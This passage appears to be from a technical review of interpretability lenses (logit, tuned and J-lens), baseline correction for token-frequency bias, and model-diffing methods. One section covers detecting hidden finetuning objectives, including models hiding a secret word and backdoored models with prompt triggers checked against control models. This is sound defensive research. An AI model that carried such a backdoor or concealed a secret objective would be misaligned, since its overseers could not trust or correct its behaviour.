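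ADL then decodes the average difference with the logit lens and with Patchscope, a method that inserts the difference into a short prompt and records the token the model predicts next. The researchers also add the difference to the finetuned model's hidden states while it generates text, which makes the text more like the finetuning data. Patchscope worked better than the logit lens, and 20 to 80 per cent of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the finetuning, depending on the type of model.

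This procedure is designed to measure a constant offset. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so ADL measures how finetuning moved the model's average hidden state. A researcher who had only the finetuned model and subtracted its mean logits on ordinary text would remove this signal.

The tests covered 33 models finetuned from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some had trained on bad advice, some hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers. An AI agent based on GPT-5 had to work out each model's training objective, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad topic, and higher scores required specific details. Some agents received the ADL results, while others could only chat with the models.

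| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Answers graded 2 or higher (%) | Answers graded 4 or higher (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With ADL | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| With ADL | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Chat only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which trains an auxiliary network to find features that differ between two models, later scored about as well as ADL on the models trained on false facts or bad advice.

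Minder and colleagues argue that these models are unrealistically easy to read. All the training samples shared a topic, so a model could lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. To test this, they replaced the finetuned model's component along the average difference with the corresponding component from the original model. Predictions on the finetuning data got worse, and for two of three models predictions on ordinary text improved, as one would expect from overfitting. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no detectable trace.

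Mixing pretraining text into the finetuning data removed most of the signal. With 40,000 finetuning samples, adding a tenth as much ordinary text already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above grade 2. Mixing also weakened learning, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest amount of added text brought the trace down to baseline but also made the model learn the false facts less well. An ADL readout without traces therefore doesn't show that finetuning changed nothing.

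*Diff Mining*, which shares authors with the ADL paper, subtracts lists of token scores instead of vectors. At each position of an ordinary text, it subtracts the original model's output logits from the finetuned model's, then counts how often each token is among those that rose most. It found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture, from no pretraining text to twice as much pretraining text as finetuning text. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subtracting lists, because Diff Mining also uses the last layer and counts top-ranked tokens where ADL averages.

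Comparing two models also picks up incidental differences between them. Finetuning can change a token's offset, as Kobayashi and colleagues found in GPT-2, and that change doesn't cancel. The format of the training data also leaves traces. One group of tokens that Diff Mining extracted from a model trained on cake-baking and programming documents was almost entirely capitalised fragments of headings. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) described differences between models in sentences, and named the secret word for most models that were hiding one. It did worse than ADL on models trained on bad advice, possibly because its descriptions put format labels ahead of the subject.

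A control model can separate some of these effects from the behaviour of interest. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, studied models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For each model, they trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. In comparisons with the original model alone, two results looked like detections: refusal words in one readout, and the trigger's high rank in a list of tokens that the finetuned weights had learned to respond to. Comparison with the controls showed that neither was evidence of a backdoor. When the researchers decoded differences in weights through the J-lens, the same unrelated tokens rose in many layers, so subtracting the original model did not guarantee a list free of default tokens.

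### Matched baselines in Anthropic's experiments

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a baseline of similar prompts to build vectors for concepts. The researchers gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about {concept}", recorded the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the mean state from the same prompt filled in with 100 other concepts. This removes the effects of the wording, the position and the model being about to answer. It can't remove properties that vary with the concept but aren't part of its meaning, such as how common its name is.

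The researchers then split each vector into a part they could build from 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, then replaced the J-lens part with that of a different item. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder instead. The claim that the J-lens part controls what the model reports is therefore based on interventions as well as a token list.

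A second baseline leaves out the instruction under study. The model copied an unrelated sentence while following an instruction to think about something, such as citrus fruits, or to ignore it. In a third condition, it received no such instruction. For categories and sums, a trial counted as positive if the target reached the top of the J-lens list at any layer and position. This test is lenient because a token with a high default score could pass it easily, but the positive rate without the instruction was about zero. The rate was substantial under "think about X" and lower, but still above zero, under "ignore X".

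The near-zero baseline rules out a constant offset as the explanation, but the no-instruction prompt never mentions the target. According to the same paper, mentioning a concept can bring it into the readout almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. Comparing "think" with "ignore" therefore gives better evidence of control, because both prompts name the target.

A related experiment applied the lens to the same passage each time and changed only the question before it. Words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage when the model was asked which part of speech would come next, but at none when it only had to predict the next word, even though it correctly predicted an adjective. Token identity can't explain this difference, but the question about parts of speech may have primed grammatical terms.

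### One token against another

Researchers also compare two tokens on a single input, for example to ask whether a state favours "bug" or "insect". As a derivation in *MetaSteer* (2026) shows, the softmax denominator cancels in this comparison, so the gap between two log-probabilities equals the gap between the logits. The tokens' own offsets don't cancel:

z(A) − z(B) = (u_A − u_B) · (g × s + b)

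In the breakfast example, "the" leads "coffee" by 1 point. Its usual lead is 5 points, so the state has shifted the margin 4 points towards "coffee". The margin alone shows only which token the lens scores higher, so finding what the input contributed requires comparing the margin with its usual value.

*Sparse Readout Prism* reports that, for "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5 2B scores "bug" 20.37 points above "insect". The paper's method expresses each token's row as the average row of the vocabulary plus a weighted sum of learned features and a small residual. The average row adds the same amount to every logit, so it cancels in the margin between two tokens, but it never affected their ranking. The 20.37 points still include any difference between "bug" and "insect" that also appears on unrelated text. The largest contributions come from features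 related to software defects, which suggests that the context matters, although those features could also contribute something on other inputs.

For the same reason, scoring each token against the vocabulary average, another option in the paper, leaves the order unchanged.

Taking the same margin on a second input does remove the two offsets:

[z_A(bug) − z_A(insect)] − [z_B(bug) − z_B(insect)] = (u_bug − u_insect) · (g × (s_A − s_B))

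Here A could be the software prompt and B a prompt about garden pests. If "bug" led by 20 points on the first and by 12 on the second, the software context would account for 8 of the 20 points. Tuomi's anchor margins have this form, but without the normalisation. *Sparse Readout Prism* applies the same idea to the features behind a single word. It selects the eight features whose contributions to the word's score differ most between one sense and the others. On new sentences, these features identified the intended sense of 20 ambiguous words with a balanced accuracy of 89.9 per cent in Qwen3.5 2B. When the researchers shuffled the sense labels before selecting the features, accuracy fell to 40.8 per cent.

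## Do trained and gradient-based lenses remove the bias?

The tuned lens and the J-lens both apply a fitted map to the hidden state before the model's output step. The map makes earlier layers easier to read, but whether it removes bias depends on the kind of bias. A lens has an output mismatch if its average readout over ordinary text differs from the model's average prediction on the same text. It has base rates if some tokens usually score higher than others, even if they also do in the model's own output.

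Removing the output mismatch can make the base rates of common tokens larger. These invented figures are average probabilities over many inputs:

| Token | Model's output | Logit lens, layer 6 | Fitted lens, layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Garland | 0.0001% | 4% | 0.0001% |

The fitted lens matches the model on both tokens and no longer shows "Garland" everywhere. But it gives "the" ten times the average probability that the logit lens did, so a researcher has to subtract more to find what is unusual about a state.

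### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues designed the tuned lens to remove the output mismatch. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, they start from the fact that the final hidden state is the state at layer l plus everything the later layers add to it. The logit lens in effect sets those additions to zero. If the later layers add much the same vector on most inputs, zero is a poor substitute, so the tuned lens adds a learned constant c instead. It also multiplies the state by a learned matrix A, because the coordinate system drifts from layer to layer:

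TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + c)

Each layer has its own A and c. Training starts with A as the identity matrix and adjusts both to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens readout. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The training target is the model's predicted distribution rather than the actual next token, so learning things about the text that the model hasn't learned would not reduce the loss.

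To measure the output mismatch, Belrose and colleagues averaged each distribution over all positions and then compared the averages:

mismatch = KL( average model output ‖ average lens readout )

For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens had a mismatch of 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even though both it and the tuned lens kept the model's last layer. The tuned lens had a far smaller mismatch. At 4 bits, the tokens that the model usually predicts get about a sixteenth of their normal average probability (as a geometric mean). For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they date from 2023 and the logit lens was already known to work badly on GPT-Neo.

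Belrose and colleagues object to the mismatch because they treat the layers as successive forecasts of the next token. A rational forecaster's predictions shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, and anyone who knew which tokens the logit lens underrates could profit by betting against it. That standard suits forecasting, but not measuring what a particular input has added to a state.

A small mismatch is also only weak evidence that a lens works. A lens that always returned the current input token would reproduce a long text's token frequencies on average, so it would appear nearly unbiased without predicting anything. The logit lens comes close to this on BLOOM and OPT 125M, where its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

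### Why matching the output restores common tokens

Suppose a lens could add a separate constant k(t) to each token's logit. If p(t) is the model's probability for the token and q(t) is the lens's, the training loss changes with k(t) at the rate

average of q(t) − average of p(t)

At the minimum, this rate is zero for every token, so the lens gives each token the same average probability as the model does. The tuned lens can only approximate this result, because its constant has only as many entries as a hidden state and passes through the final normalisation.

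If the state at some layer contains no usable information about the next token, the best the lens can do is return the model's average output on every input. Kobayashi and colleagues found that GPT-2's average output is close to the corpus frequencies, so the lens would show roughly the unigram distribution. Even when the state is informative, the training target includes token frequency. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a model's prediction as a unigram distribution with an input-dependent weight, multiplied by a contribution from the context.

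In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues found that the matrix A was close to the identity in the first third of the model. Removing the constant there almost eliminated the difference between the tuned-lens and logit-lens readouts. In these layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens therefore comes from a vector that is the same for every input. The paper concludes that the tuned lens ignores the input there, but the lens's readout still depends on the hidden state, as it does with the logit lens.

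Lens bias matters for any claim about common words in early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the ten most frequent tokens make up over 75 per cent of the tuned lens's top predictions at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B. It is disputed whether this result describes the model or the lens.

### A tuned lens as a robustness check

Researchers also use small tuned lenses to check negative results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when added to its hidden states. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered the model but the logit lens failed at every layer, meaning that the right answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens in no more than 10 per cent of examples.

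The logit lens might have failed only because earlier layers use different coordinates. To test this, Nadaf trained a restricted tuned lens that can rescale and shift each entry of the state but cannot mix entries:

T(h) = (1 + δ) × h + c

Here δ and c each have one number per entry. Training minimised the squared distance between T(h) and the final hidden state, not the KL divergence between predictions. The new lens closed only 1 of 14 gaps between steering and decoding, so simple differences in scale or offset are an unlikely explanation. The full tuned lens could also undo a rotation, but this lens cannot because it does not mix entries.

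The check also doesn't correct for base rates. Minimizing the squared error makes the average of T(h) equal the average final state, so the lens adds the final layer's usual bias toward certain tokens to every readout. If function words then fill the top ten, an answer ranked fifteenth counts as missing even if it normally ranks in the thousands. Subtracting each token's mean logit before taking the top ten would test for this.

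Nadaf's other check shows how a trained decoder can exploit base rates. A small neural network trained to read the answers closed 5 of 10 gaps. It also appeared to succeed in six further cases on the task of naming an object's colour, with more than 82 per cent of answers in its top ten. A control task showed that these six were false positives, in which the network was exploiting how often each colour occurs as an answer.

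### The J-lens

The J-lens computes its map from the model's derivatives instead of training one to match the output. A derivative measures how much an output changes when an input changes. If the later layers turned a one-entry state h into 3h + 5, the derivative would be 3, because adding a constant doesn't affect it. For vectors, the derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, whose entries measure the effect of each input entry on each output entry.

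Gurnee and colleagues ran a model on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to its pretraining data. At each position t, they calculated how a small change in the hidden state at layer l would change the final state at that position and at every later position t′. They then averaged over positions and prompts:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax( U · norm( J(l) h ) )

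Setting J(l) to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The averaging is meant to separate a state's general tendency to make the model say a word from how the model uses that state in one context. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect was measured on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last block sometimes added noisy tokens to the readout. Ten prompts were enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses, and more prompts brought modest gains.

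None of these steps subtracts a token's usual score. The logit splits into the same three terms as under the logit lens, with J(l) h in place of h. The J-lens ends with the same normalisation, so the bias term, u · b, is unchanged, and in GPT-2 it adds the same preference for common words to every readout. The average term is also generally nonzero.

With RMSNorm, the J-lens logit takes a simpler form. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes it as the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed vector d for each token, divided by a scale r that all tokens share at that position:

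z = (d · h) / r

If h̄ is the average hidden state at that layer, then d · h = d · h̄ + d · (h − h̄), and the d · h̄ term raises the scores of some tokens on every input.

A small example shows that correcting the coordinates and correcting the base rate are separate jobs. Suppose the later layers swap the two entries of a state, the average state is (2, 1) and the state under study is (2, 3). The row for "the" is (1, 4) and the row for "coffee" is (3, 0). Leaving out the shared scale, the scores are:

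| Readout | the | coffee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | 14 | 6 |
| Logit lens minus usual score | 8 | 0 |
| J-lens | 11 | 9 |
| J-lens minus usual score | 2 | 6 |

Only the last readout ranks "coffee" first. The J-lens maps the state into the right coordinates, where the change points towards "coffee", but "the" still ranks first in the raw list because its usual score is 9, compared with 3 for "coffee".

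### The missing intercept

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) ask what the average Jacobian approximates. Let y be the average final state at the present and later positions, and let μ be the mean of h. The best straight-line prediction of y from h has a slope matrix W and an intercept:

predicted y = W h + (average of y − W μ)

If hidden states follow a multivariate normal distribution, W is exactly the average Jacobian. The J-lens formula uses this slope but leaves out the intercept.

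Leaving it out might look like a baseline correction, since the tuned lens's constant c plays a similar role to the intercept. Writing h as μ + (h − μ) shows that it isn't one:

| Readout before the final normalisation | Constant part | Part that depends on the input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight-line fit with intercept | average of y | W (h − μ) |
| J-lens | W μ | W (h − μ) |
| Baseline-corrected | none | W (h − μ) |

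The fit with an intercept includes the average final state, which carries the model's usual preference for common words. The J-lens replaces that vector with the average state at layer l, multiplied by W. The new vector may favour different tokens, which need not be frequent. This algebra holds for any matrix W, so it doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption.

The claim that W equals the average Jacobian depends on hidden states having a bell-shaped distribution. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real hidden states are far from bell-shaped, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for an error from this kind of mismatch and found that in Qwen3 8B it shrinks towards the output, which would help to explain why the J-lens is hard to read in early layers.

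### Which directions and positions dominate the average

Ostrow and colleagues explain the average Jacobian by asking which changes to a hidden state survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the size of the average effect is a product of three factors:

|J v| = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average size of the effect on the final states. Lag coherence is high when the effect is similar at all the later positions, as it might be for a document's topic, and low when it changes from word to word, as it might for parts of speech. Context coherence is high when the effect is the same in different texts. If a change moves the final state by (1, 0) in one text and by (−1, 0) in another, the average effect is zero and so is the context coherence.

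These factors describe the effect of changing the state along a direction, not how often the direction is present. The J-lens would be well suited to finding a direction that has the same effect in every text but is present in only a few. If such a direction is instead present in nearly every state, the J-lens passes that constant content on just as strongly.

The singular value decomposition of J makes the link to tokens explicit. It gives pairs of input directions vᵢ and output directions oᵢ, each pair with a strength σᵢ. Ignoring the gain, a token's J-lens vector is

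d = sum over i of σᵢ (oᵢ · u) vᵢ

A token whose row u aligns with a strong output direction gets a long vector d, so its score varies more between inputs. A long row inflates scores under the logit lens in the same way. The token's usual score also rises if the average state lies along the matching input direction. Dividing by the standard deviation is therefore still useful for finding anomalies with the J-lens.

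The evidence for this theory comes mostly from small models. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables, and changed the theory's three factors one at a time. The J-lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. They haven't tested whether the three factors explain which words appear in a large model's readouts.

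Yan and colleagues looked at positions instead of directions. For each pair of positions in Qwen3 8B, they measured the squared size of the Jacobian and found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbour, which favours the next few tokens. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. So although the J-lens averages over 128-token texts, a minority of position pairs largely determines it.

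Keeping only the top 20 per cent of pairs raised concept recall from 18.7 to 22.1, averaged over six tasks, while keeping only the top 1 per cent lowered it to 16.5. This measure counts the combinations of layer and position where an expected concept appears in the top ten. It includes no prompts where the concept should be absent, so a filter that raised the concept words on every input would also score well.

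### Three lenses on the same prompts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on identifying Mars, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, on a scale where the last layer is 100. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 on.

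The tuned lens reportedly tends to "skip ahead" to the model's output. Its training rewards this, since decoding an early state as "red", the eventual output, lowers the loss more than decoding it as "Mars". A reference distribution from unrelated text wouldn't fix this, because the lens really does score "red" higher than usual on this prompt. A researcher would have to compare the readout with the model's final output at the same position.

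In a larger test on six sets of prompts, the J-lens found the known intermediate words most reliably on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, including the one with multi-step questions like the Mars prompt. The tuned lens came last, and it found almost nothing on the two sets where the researchers read the state at a full stop or a line break. The next token is hard to predict at those positions, so a lens trained to match the output mostly shows general continuations.

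The order was almost reversed when the lenses were ranked by agreement with the model's actual next-token distribution. The tuned lens came first, and the J-lens did worse than the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they want the J-lens to show intermediate steps rather than an early prediction of the output.

The recovery test does not measure a false-positive rate. An intermediate word counted as found if it entered the top k at any layer, so a word that usually scores high had many chances to be counted. Running each lens on matched prompts without the intermediate step would give this rate. The intervention results are less vulnerable to this problem. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens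 direction. Swapping one intermediate for another also flipped the answer more often with the J-lens.

The same paper gives a direct sign that fitted lenses can have defaults. Its template lens, which extends the J-lens to words of several tokens, builds a direction for each word from the average state just before that word, minus the average for all words. A small set of words still ranked near the top on many transcripts where they had no apparent relevance. The paper doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that the subtraction centres the word directions and not the states the lens reads, so the average state still gives each word its own constant score. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the recurring words from the vocabulary, a fix they call unprincipled. Subtracting each word's mean score instead would keep those words available when they are relevant.

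### Choosing a reference for each lens

For a well-fitted tuned lens, the model's own average output is a good first reference at every layer, because training makes the lens's average probabilities approach it. A researcher can then calculate PMI without running the lens on comparison inputs. Standardised scores still need those inputs, because they also depend on how much each token's score varies at a given layer, which can't be calculated from the average output.

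The J-lens's construction doesn't tie its average readout to the model's output or to corpus frequencies, so a researcher has to run it on comparison inputs and record each token's mean score at every layer. In an RMSNorm model, storing the average hidden state h̄ is nearly enough. The corrected score is then d · (h − h̄) / r, where r is still the scale for the full state h.

The reference must also use the same output step as the reading. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied a J-lens fitted on the base version of Olmo 3 7B to three later versions of the model. The researchers read layer 23 at 30 places just before a carried digit in written-out additions, and at 30 places just before a result. They decoded each state with the later model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix, and again with those of the base model. The median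 ranks of the correct next token were:

| Version of the model | Before the carry, own output step | Before the carry, base output step | Before the result, own output step | Before the result, base output step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| After preference training | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fully post-trained | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The hidden states and the J-lens map are the same in both readings, so the output step alone moves the token from about 50,000th place to second. Belrose and colleagues found much milder effects when they moved a tuned lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on LLaMA 13B. But their figures average over all positions, so a failure at only a few would not show.

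Part of the drop before the carry could come from an offset that the later models' output steps add to other tokens' logits. Subtracting the mean logits from unrelated positions, decoded with each model's own output step, would show how much of the drop this correction can remove.

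## When does a correction change the conclusion?

Subtracting a reference changes almost every number in a readout, but it changes only some of the conclusions researchers draw, depending on which scores they compared.

### Sorting claims by what they compare

Mean subtraction takes the same amount from a token's logit on every input at a given layer, so the amount cancels when a researcher compares that token's logits on two inputs. This guarantee doesn't extend to ranks, as an invented readout at one layer shows:

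| Token | Usual logit | Brewing article | Bread recipe | Article, corrected | Recipe, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| of | 5 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| yeast | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| hops | −1 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

"Yeast" scores one point higher on the article than on the recipe, both before and after the correction. In the raw lists, it ranks second on the article and third on the recipe. In the corrected lists, it is still second on the article, now behind "hops", but first on the recipe. A researcher who compared ranks would have to reverse the conclusion, because the subtraction changed other tokens' scores relative to the score for "yeast".

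Other common claims divide in the same way:

| What the researcher compares | Can mean subtraction change the result? |
| --- | --- |
| One token's logit on two inputs, same layer | No |
| The gap between two tokens on one input with the same gap on another, same layer | No |
| A model's answers with and without an intervention | No, because the answers don't pass through the lens |
| One token's rank on two inputs | Yes |
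| The top tokens on one input | Yes |
| Two tokens on one input | Yes |
| One token's logit at two layers | Yes, if its usual score differs between the layers |
| One token's logit in two models | Yes, if its usual score differs between the models |
| Two lenses, by the rank they give a chosen token | Yes |

For two tokens on one input, the correction reverses the order only if the leading token's usual lead is larger than its lead here:

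μ(A) − μ(B) > z(A) − z(B)

A researcher can use the size of a word's lead to judge how much a claim depends on the reference before measuring one. In the Qwen3.5 2B example, "bug" led "insect" by 20.37 points in a sentence about software. Subtracting the reference would put "insect" first only if "bug" usually led by more than that, which is hard to believe of two ordinary nouns. Subtraction could reverse a lead of half a point much more easily.

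A comparison across layers depends on which reference the researcher subtracts. Suppose the logit for "coffee" rises from 1 at layer 10 to 3 at layer 20, while its usual logit rises from −1 to 3. Subtracting the usual logit at each layer gives a corrected score that falls from 2 to 0, so an apparent increase in coffee content becomes a decrease. Subtracting log corpus frequency or the bias term could not cause this reversal, because either one changes the token's logit by the same amount at every layer.

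The entries marked "No" hold for logits and for subtraction of a fixed amount. If the corrected logits go through the softmax again, each token's probability depends on all the other tokens' logits, so a comparison of one token's probability between two inputs can reverse. Projecting out a frequency direction changes a token's logit by different amounts on different inputs, so it can change even a comparison of that token's logits between two inputs. Dividing by a token's standard deviation keeps the direction of the logit comparison but changes the size of the difference relative to other tokens.

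A claim in the "Yes" rows may still be correct. The correction sometimes reverses the finding, as it did when Oh and colleagues compared the frequency ranks of top tokens in the web-trained model. In other cases it changes the numbers a lot but not the conclusion.

### The J-lens on GPT-2

Baseline correction changed the conclusion in some tests of the J-lens on GPT-2 but not in others. The tests followed a comment by phoenix on LessWrong, under Anthropic's summary of its J-lens paper. Phoenix reported that the constant offset from GPT-2's final bias correlates with log token frequency at about 0.67. Subtracting this offset made the top J-lens tokens rarer and more specific. In GPT-2 small they ended up below the median frequency, but phoenix didn't find this in GPT-2 large. This difference fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that deleting the bias distorts the small model's predictions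 far more than the large model's.

phoenix also suggested that the constant inflates two of Anthropic's estimates: that the J-lens patterns hold a few dozen concepts at a time, and that they account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The GPT-2 results don't support this. Anthropic measured the share of activity by splitting vectors into J-lens directions, and the bias enters only afterwards, in the final normalisation. phoenix had no access to Claude's internals, and results from GPT-2 can't show whether Claude has such a bias at all.

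The author of a later LessWrong post, a self-described beginner working on an Intel Mac, tried to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 small and tested the frequency explanation along the way. The author fitted the lens on 30 sequences and then ran 60 new prompts. At each layer, the measure was the median rank that a lens gave to the token the full model would predict next. The offset's correlation with log frequency came out at 0.656, close to phoenix's figure. Subtracting the offset from both lenses changed the median ranks at layer 0 as follows:

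| Lens | Raw | Offset subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | 43 | 910 |
| J-lens | 2,759 | 40,992 |

The logit lens did better than the other lens at all 11 layers, with or without subtracting the offsets. The correction could have changed this result, because subtracting the same offsets from two readouts can move a token by different amounts in each.

The correction did change how the layer 0 result should be read, because the median rank worsened from 43 to 910 out of 50,257. This suggests that much of the logit lens's apparent success at layer 0 came from the offset. A fixed list of tokens sorted by frequency would also do quite well on this measure without using the input, so a median rank of 43 is weaker evidence than it seems that the state already points towards the next token. In Gupta and colleagues' token counts from English Wikipedia, the 100 most frequent tokens make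 up about 40 to 45 per cent of the text, and the 1,000 most frequent make up 60 to 65 per cent. The list would therefore give the actual next token a median rank between 100 and 1,000. It would probably do better still on a model's own top predictions, which lean towards common words.

The J-lens's corrected rank of 40,992 is worse than the rank of about 25,000 expected from a random ordering. This may be because the author removed only the bias term and left the average term in. If the J-lens maps the average layer-0 state to a vector that favours uncommon tokens, the average term would push likely next tokens down the list. Subtracting each token's mean logit under each lens would test this and could also change the comparison.

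The author then tried a sparser J-lens, keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in the fitted matrix. This version beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. However, only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and the top five were all filler, such as commas and spaces. Most of the remaining matrix entries belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. The sparse lens had scored better by giving nearly the same list of common tokens for every prompt, so the author withdrew the claim of success. Mean subtraction would also have exposed the problem, because a readout that never changes has a corrected score of zero for every token.

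The tests don't settle whether the J-lens is useful on GPT-2. The author fitted it on far fewer sequences than Anthropic did, although refitting on 150 sequences didn't change the outcome. Excluding the first 32 positions from the fit mattered more, improving the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but this was still much worse than the logit lens. The tests covered only GPT-2 small and medium, which have 124 million and 355 million parameters, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

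The choice of measure also favours the logit lens. In Anthropic's own paper, the J-lens agreed less well than the logit lens with the model's next-token prediction through most of the network, so the main GPT-2 result doesn't contradict the paper. The result on a second measure is harder to reconcile with it, because the J-lens should be good at anticipating later tokens. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the logit lens gave tokens up to five places ahead log-probabilities that were 8 to 9 points better. But distant tokens are hard to predict, so a lens can score well on this measure if its output resembles the corpus frequencies. The author reported the offset check only for ranks, not for these log-probabilities.

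Results on larger models are better. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He and two colleagues fitted the J-lens on 25 prompts and skipped the first four tokens of each, which had unusually large norms. They judged that the results replicated on three of the six sets of test prompts, which covered multilingual text, typos and word associations. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the team made errors or because the model was weaker. On questions that need an unstated intermediate fact, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact. Nanda attributes this to the questions being too easy.

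### Do models guess frequent tokens first?

Gupta and colleagues claim that models propose frequent tokens early and refine them later. This claim depends on top-token lists, so an offset can affect it. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and read four models with tuned lenses. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75 per cent of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80 per cent of those early predictions. The researchers reason that a model with little context does best by relying on corpus statistics.

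The logit lens gives almost the opposite result for the same states, with most of its top tokens in early layers falling outside the 1,000 most frequent. Gupta and colleagues consider this a failure of the logit lens, and suggest that rare tokens dominate simply because there are tens of thousands of them. However, the tuned lens may itself create the frequent-token pattern, since its training rewards average predictions when a state contains little the lens can use.

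To address this worry, they first averaged each token's probability over many prefixes, at each layer and for both lenses. The tuned lens's averages matched those of the model's final output, while the logit lens greatly underestimated the probability of frequent tokens in early layers. They conclude from this that the tuned lens does not put extra probability on frequent tokens.

However, the training objective already pushes these averages to agree, so even a lens trained on states with no information would pass the check, with the most common token first on every input. An example with ten inputs shows how equal averages can go with very different lists:

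| Readout | Probability of "the" | Average | Inputs on which "the" ranks first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final layer | 50% on one input, 0% on nine | 5% | 1 |
| First layer | 5% on all ten, every other token lower | 5% | 10 |

The average probabilities therefore can't show whether the preference for "the" comes from the state or from the constant that the tuned lens adds.

As a second check, Gupta and colleagues trained new tuned lenses for Pythia 6.9B and cut the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most frequent top token in early layers. They take this as evidence that the bias toward "the" is in the early states themselves.

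This is better evidence, because the change should have weakened any preference that training had put into the lens. Suppose the loss gives each token's term a weight w(t). A lens that could set every token's probability freely would then minimise the loss with

q(t) = w(t) × p(t) / sum of w × p over the whole vocabulary

For "the", with an average probability of 5 per cent and a weight of 0.001, this gives about 0.005 per cent, so "the" should have almost disappeared, but it didn't.

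However, a tuned lens can't set each token's probability separately. The other frequent tokens kept their full weight, so a lens that learned to raise "of", "in" and "a" might have raised "the" along with them. Reducing the weight of all ten tokens together would be a stronger test. Training the lens on hidden states paired with the outputs of unrelated prompts would be another. If "the" still ranked first in the early readouts, the pattern can arise without any information from the hidden states.

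Gupta and colleagues also point out that they trained the lens for every layer with the same loss, yet frequent tokens dominate only in early layers. The lens explanation also predicts this pattern, because training pushes a lens toward average predictions only where the state contains little information about the next token, which is mostly in early layers. Anthropic found that the two lenses differ in early layers mainly by the tuned lens's constant, which also favours the lens explanation.

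Mean subtraction can't settle the dispute, because it removes the default that the claim is about. Subtracting each token's usual score at layer 1 would remove a preference for "the" whether it came from the model or from the lens. The correction can still show whether early readouts contain anything beyond a default. They seem to, since about a fifth of the early frequent-token choices agree with the final prediction. A lens that always gave one fixed token would probably agree less often, because the ten most frequent tokens together make up only about a third of final predictions.

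The paper's other findings about depth have the same weakness. When the final prediction is a determiner such as "the", it first tops the tuned-lens list at around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so near layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier words need less computation. But if "the" tops most early lists regardless of the input, it will also top them early on inputs where it is the final prediction. A fairer measure would be how much more often it tops the list on those inputs than on others.

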